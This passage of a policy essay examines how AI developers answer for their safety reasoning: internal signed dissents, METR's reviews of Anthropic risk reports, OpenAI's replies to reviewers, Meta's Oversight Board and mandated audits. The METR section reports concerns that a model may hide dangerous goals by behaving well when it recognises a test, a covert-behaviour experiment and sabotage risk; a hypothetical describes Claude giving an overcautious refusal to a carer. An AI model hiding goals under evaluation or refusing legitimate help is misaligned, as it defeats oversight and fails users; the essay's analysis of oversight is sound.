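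The laws and Anthropic's channel are both for people who have seen a violation or a serious danger. An employee who discovers that Anthropic skipped a required risk report can use the channel. If she thinks the requirement is too weak, she has nothing to report, because everyone is following the rule she objects to. SB 53 would probably not protect her for arguing the point with an outside expert, since it lists the people she may tell. By contrast, a judge can dissent just because they see the case differently, without evidence of wrongdoing.

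### A signed opinion with each rule change

A company could put its staff in a position closer to a judge's by publishing minority opinions. Whenever it changed an important rule, anyone who had worked on the change and opposed it could write a signed opinion of, say, 1,500 words. The drafters would have to see the opinion before the decision was final, and the company would publish it with their answer.

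Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 would have been a good occasion for staff to argue against the company's rules. The company had committed to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

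An employee who opposed this might have argued that a promise to stop even if others don't puts pressure on rivals and governments, and that the pressure disappears once the promise depends on what they do. She could have added that Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances if it has a clear lead, but admits that it often won't know whether those conditions apply. The company would be judging its own lead while having a commercial reason to find that it had none. Anthropic might have a convincing reply, and including it would improve its published reasons.

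Such an opinion, unlike the public comments on OpenAI's rules, would come from a motivated opponent who had seen the record. The promise to publish it would produce the argument and, if the company kept that promise, an answer to it.

Candour is the most obvious difficulty. People who know that a disagreement may become public might say less in meetings, and managers might stop inviting sceptics to them. The Supreme Court has this problem too, but the majority can't choose who sits on the case. Because a company can choose who takes part, it would have to give the right to dissent to particular posts, such as the head of each safety team, so that it couldn't avoid criticism by excluding sceptics.

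Signing an opinion also exposes the writer to retaliation. Readers would notice if the company fired her the next week, but not if it passed her over for promotion a year later. Publishing opinions anonymously would protect her somewhat, and a board member could confirm that the writer worked on the rule, but colleagues on a team of six would still guess who she was. A company could offer stronger protection by appointing a few internal reviewers for a single fixed term of several years with guaranteed pay, as Germany does with its constitutional judges. These reviewers might lose touch with the technical work, so I would also let them publish opinions by other staff.

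Some objections will contain information that could help criminals or competitors, and the company will need to remove it. If the people who made the rule also decide what to cut, they can remove the best argument and claim it was confidential. In Anthropic's pilot, both sets of reviewers read the full text and could comment on the redactions, which suggests a partial remedy. Giving someone other than the drafters the final say over cuts to a dissent would be better still.

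A company might also stage dissent by publishing mild objections to show how open it is. Requiring a dissent with every change would make this worse, because someone would have to make up an objection whenever no one disagreed. The company should publish dissents only when someone wants to write one, and readers shouldn't treat silence as agreement, because appeals judges often keep quiet to avoid trouble. A trusted outsider could compare drafts to check whether the dissents were doing any good, as researchers could with retired justices' papers.

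The hardest condition to meet is that the company must face a consequence for not answering objections. No higher court will overturn the rule. But if the company ignored a signed warning and the harm then occurred, the victims' lawyers would quote the warning to show that the company had known about the risk. The company's own lawyers will therefore advise against publishing dissents, or even against letting employees write their objections down.

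## Can outside reviewers make an AI developer answer for its reasoning?

A company's lawyers can discourage employees from writing down their objections, but they have less control over people who work for someone else. An outside reviewer can call an argument weak without risking a job or a shareholding. But the reviewer needs the company's evidence, and the company can set conditions for sharing it. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, has since written several more reviews, and the conditions have changed.

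### When Anthropic must invite a reviewer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version has significant omissions. Omissions count as significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.

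A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial reason. Anthropic decides whether a model meets either condition. If Anthropic publishes a report on such a model almost in full, it doesn't need an outside reviewer, presumably because anyone can check the argument. But people who could check it may have no reason to spend a month doing so.

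The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained this power in April, along with the power to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

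The reviewer must assess whether the report gives enough information and is well reasoned. The review must also cover "areas of disagreement", recommend ways to reduce risk, and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

The policy's rules on risk reports and governance don't require Anthropic to reply to reviewers. Each new report must discuss changes in the company's safety practices and any goals it has missed, but it doesn't have to discuss what reviewers said about the last report. Anthropic could require this by adding one sentence to the policy.

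The official review also comes late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The reviewer receives it within a week of their approval and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders for feedback earlier, but the official reviewer addresses executives who have already made up their minds. Lerner and Tetlock's work on accountability suggests that such people mostly look for ways to defend what they did. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

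### One report, two reviews

According to METR (2025), both the report and METR's review went through several revisions in the 2025 pilot as the two organisations exchanged questions and drafts. In March 2026 METR made this process easier to follow by publishing two reviews, one for each version of a Claude Opus 4.6 report that assessed the same kind of risk.

Anthropic shared its sabotage risk report with METR on 11 February, and METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. METR then updated its review and published the executive summary of the earlier one alongside links to both (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

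The revision led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR thought such goals could also arise in other stages. The other was that the report should state more clearly which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in testable terms.

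METR has published the list of withdrawn objections, but for most of them it doesn't explain how Anthropic dealt with the problem. Anthropic may have supplied a missing argument or deleted the sentence that needed one.

Six significant objections remained. METR doubted, for example, that Anthropic had shown the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. One of the remaining minor objections concerned a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, however, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

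Anthropic answered some objections only in private. METR had asked for more analysis of why the new model refused fewer requests to help with safety research, but withdrew the point after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers don't know what the explanation was. In another private message, Anthropic said that an experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

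METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but METR reports only one change for confidentiality, to the wording of a minor point about training.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR's next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

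Anthropic had relied on another staff survey, and METR criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

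METR again wrote a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), to cover planned changes to the report. METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

METR accepted the company's conclusion but supplied better reasons for it. A US court reviewing a government agency could not have done this. Since a 1943 Supreme Court decision, courts have had to judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave, even if they can think of better ones. METR's approach is sensible for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is, but it puts less pressure on the company to write a better report. METR reduced this problem by judging the conclusion and the argument separately.

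### What Anthropic removed

In October 2026, Anthropic offered METR much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders "employee-like access" and lets them report their conclusions. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

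Five days later, METR published a review under the older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. After feedback, METR changed some wording and improved some of its methodology, but kept all its conclusions. A reviewer may still be cautious when the developer has a veto it doesn't use, though there is no sign of that here.

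METR published two more documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The dispute was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative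 than "less than two", an objection nobody could have raised without reading the private version.

The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tried to measure the acceleration directly. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and let it interview staff. By Brinsa's account, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times as fast.

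Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, a reason METR reported without endorsing. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

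Anthropic's reason is serious, because someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly should not want a company to publish instructions for going faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. The terms for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR had started work in August, so the narrower promise has probably not had a proper test yet.

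A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He suggests that Congress use its legal power to demand the rest.

When the government relies on secret evidence in a British court, a security-cleared "special advocate" can read it and argue for the person the court has excluded. METR does something similar for the public, but its readers can't see the evidence and have no power to rule on anything, whereas a judge reads the secret evidence and can rule against the government. A committee could at least read the full text in confidence, although its members would need technical help and some of them might leak it.

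The dispute also affects whether future reviews are compulsory. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met the threshold set in its July policy, which she calls the latest version. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had not seen the unredacted assessment. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the filing for its planned share sale. Until Anthropic concludes that it has met the threshold, the policy requires a reviewer only if the Trust asks for one.

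### OpenAI's list of rejected advice

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic's policy requires in replying to a reviewer. In 2025 it planned to release gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify. It asked METR and other outsiders to examine its plans for testing how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. METR made 17 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI adopted nine and told METR why it rejected the others.

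In an appendix to the document it published with the models, OpenAI listed the recommendations it implemented separately from those it did not. This is close to what an agency does with significant comments, and METR gave its advice before OpenAI ran the final experiments. However, OpenAI did this voluntarily for one release, and the advice was about experimental methods.

OpenAI has also controlled what METR could publish about another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disclosed at the top of its evaluation post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. The lawyers may be looking for trade secrets, but the communications staff's job is to protect the company's image.

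Google and Meta have also let METR review them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Reviewing four companies at once probably makes METR less dependent on any one of them, and a company that refused to take part would stand out.

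### Reviews of risk and reviews of values

METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications up to November 2026, includes reviews of risk reports, evaluations of models and attacks on monitoring systems, but no review of a behaviour document such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The constitution acknowledges external reviewers, but readers can't learn from the acknowledgement what the reviewers objected to.

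METR's methods suit questions that evidence can settle, at least in principle, such as whether Anthropic's research doubled in speed. The union organiser who wants a letter for Spanish-speaking nurses disagrees with OpenAI about how much political manipulation to risk so that she can write to them. A reviewer could measure how often impostors ask for such letters and whether a limit on volume would stop them. But OpenAI would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and skill at testing AI models doesn't qualify anyone to decide that.

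Anthropic's criteria for choosing reviewers reflect the same difference. They cover expertise, candour and conflicts of interest, but not whose interests the reviewer represents. That is reasonable for an estimate of risk. But a company writing a rule about political letters would need criticism both from people who want more freedom to write them and from people who might receive them, and a neutral expert can't replace both.

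Some claims in behaviour documents are factual, though. Anthropic argues in its constitution that a rigid rule could teach a model to care more about avoiding blame than about helping people. A reviewer could ask for evidence of this and publish an assessment, much as METR did with the staff surveys. Anthropic would then have to defend one of its main reasons for relying on judgment, without the reviewer having to decide what values Claude should have.

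### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta (then Facebook) set up in 2020, is the closest existing body to a court for a technology company's rules. Its members include law professors, journalists and former politicians. A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can ask the board to restore a post or take one down, and Meta can also refer cases.

The board chooses a small number of cases and invites public comments on them. A panel drafts each full decision, and a majority of the board must approve it before it is published with reasons. Members who disagree can have their views included anonymously. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta doesn't have to accept them, but it must respond publicly within 60 days.

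Donald Trump's suspension is an example of this procedure. Facebook suspended him indefinitely the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the board to review the decision. The board received 9,666 public comments and asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. In May the board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend Trump, but that its rules didn't provide for an indefinite suspension. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. A minority of members also wanted suspended users to admit wrongdoing before they could return. Facebook changed the suspension to two years and published new rules for public figures during unrest.

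As the unanswered questions indicate, the board's main weakness is that it depends on Meta for information. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal revealed how many prominent users benefited from "cross-check", a programme that gave their posts extra review before Facebook enforced its rules against them. The board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. It later examined cross-check and made 32 recommendations, of which Meta accepted 26 at least in part.

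By its own count in 2025, the board found that Meta had implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That count includes unfinished work, and it gives a clearer sentence on a help page the same weight as a change in how Meta treats politicians. The board may also avoid recommending things it expects Meta to refuse. Still, it follows up on every recommendation and publishes the results, while METR's reviews of Anthropic do this only for some objections.

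The board has much less power over Meta's rules than over single posts. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and departing from its usual procedure, but by then the new rules were in force.

### A similar body for Claude

Suzanne Nossel, a free-speech advocate who joined the Oversight Board in 2021, argued in 2026 that Claude should have a body of this kind. The idea suits Anthropic's constitution rather well. Boaz Barak objected to the constitution on the grounds that people can debate a rule before a case comes up, but not a model's judgment. Published decisions on real conversations would show people what good judgment is supposed to mean in practice, much as judges have given meaning to vague words like "reasonable".

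Suppose a woman caring for her father asks Claude how much of his painkiller is safe, and Claude tells her only to call a doctor. She could argue to a board that this was the self-protective caution the constitution warns against. Anthropic might reply that Claude couldn't know whether she was caring for her father. The board would have to say which argument was better, and Anthropic could use the board's reasons in training.

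One objection is that the company would pay its own judges. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can decide not to give more. Governments also pay judges who rule against them, but US federal judges don't have to ask for a new grant every few years. A company could reduce the problem by paying for ten years in advance, or by sharing the cost with competitors through a common fund.

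The objection about narrow powers is harder to answer. Meta's board can order the company to restore a post, which gives the user what she wanted. The carer gains almost nothing if a board decides in March that Claude should have answered her in January, and Claude might answer differently if she asked again. So copying the binding part of Meta's arrangement would achieve very little here. A board for Claude would need some power over the constitution, or at least a right to a public answer whenever it recommended a change. It would also have to find cases about people who never see the conversation that harms them, such as the target of a fraud.

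### Audits by law and by agreement

Governments have begun to press for outside checks. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may have to choose their auditors before they know what standards will apply.

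An audit can be much narrower than a METR review. Anthropic already plans to commission a yearly check of whether it followed its safety policy, but under that policy the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditor could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without asking whether 16 employees were enough for a survey. If the new audits work the same way, they will help catch broken promises but leave voluntary reviewers to judge the quality of the companies' reasoning.

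A legal requirement has the advantage that a company can't cancel it after a bad result. Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. A third party with that power would be much more like a judge than METR is.

### How the reviewers meet the five conditions

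METR is candid, but it isn't quite an opponent. It accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. Anthropic may well have been right each time, but someone who stood to gain from proving it wrong would have tried harder to do so.

Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI companies' models, and admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Most seriously, Anthropic can withdraw the access METR needs for this work at any time. However, METR takes no cash from the companies, recently raised commitments of about $71 million from elsewhere, and was willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate. One possible improvement, based on Dewatripont and Tirole's model,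 is to add a second reviewer paid to make the best case that the risk is higher than the company thinks.

METR has seen far more of the record than any outside commenter on the Model Spec, but readers of its report can check its conclusions only where Anthropic has left the evidence in. Meta's board sees only what Meta agrees to show it.

Of the three companies, only Meta has a standing duty to answer outside reviewers. OpenAI chose to answer METR's 17 recommendations, and Anthropic has revised reports after criticism without having to explain why it left some objections unresolved. Publishing a reply to each significant objection would take Anthropic little work, because METR has already listed its objections and labelled them by severity.

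When Meta's Oversight Board makes a recommendation, both its argument and Meta's answer are public. The objections in METR's reviews are mostly public too, but Anthropic gave some of its best answers in private messages.

None of these reviewers can do much to penalize a company that ignores them. METR reserves the label "critical issue" for flaws serious enough to make it reject a report's main conclusion, and did not use it in its March review. If it ever does, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer will still decide what happens to the model. Investors may matter more. Once a company sells shares to the public, US law lets buyers sue if its prospectus was misleading, even if every statement in it was literally true. The company's lawyers would then have to take seriously a reviewer's finding that "less than two" should have been "roughly two".
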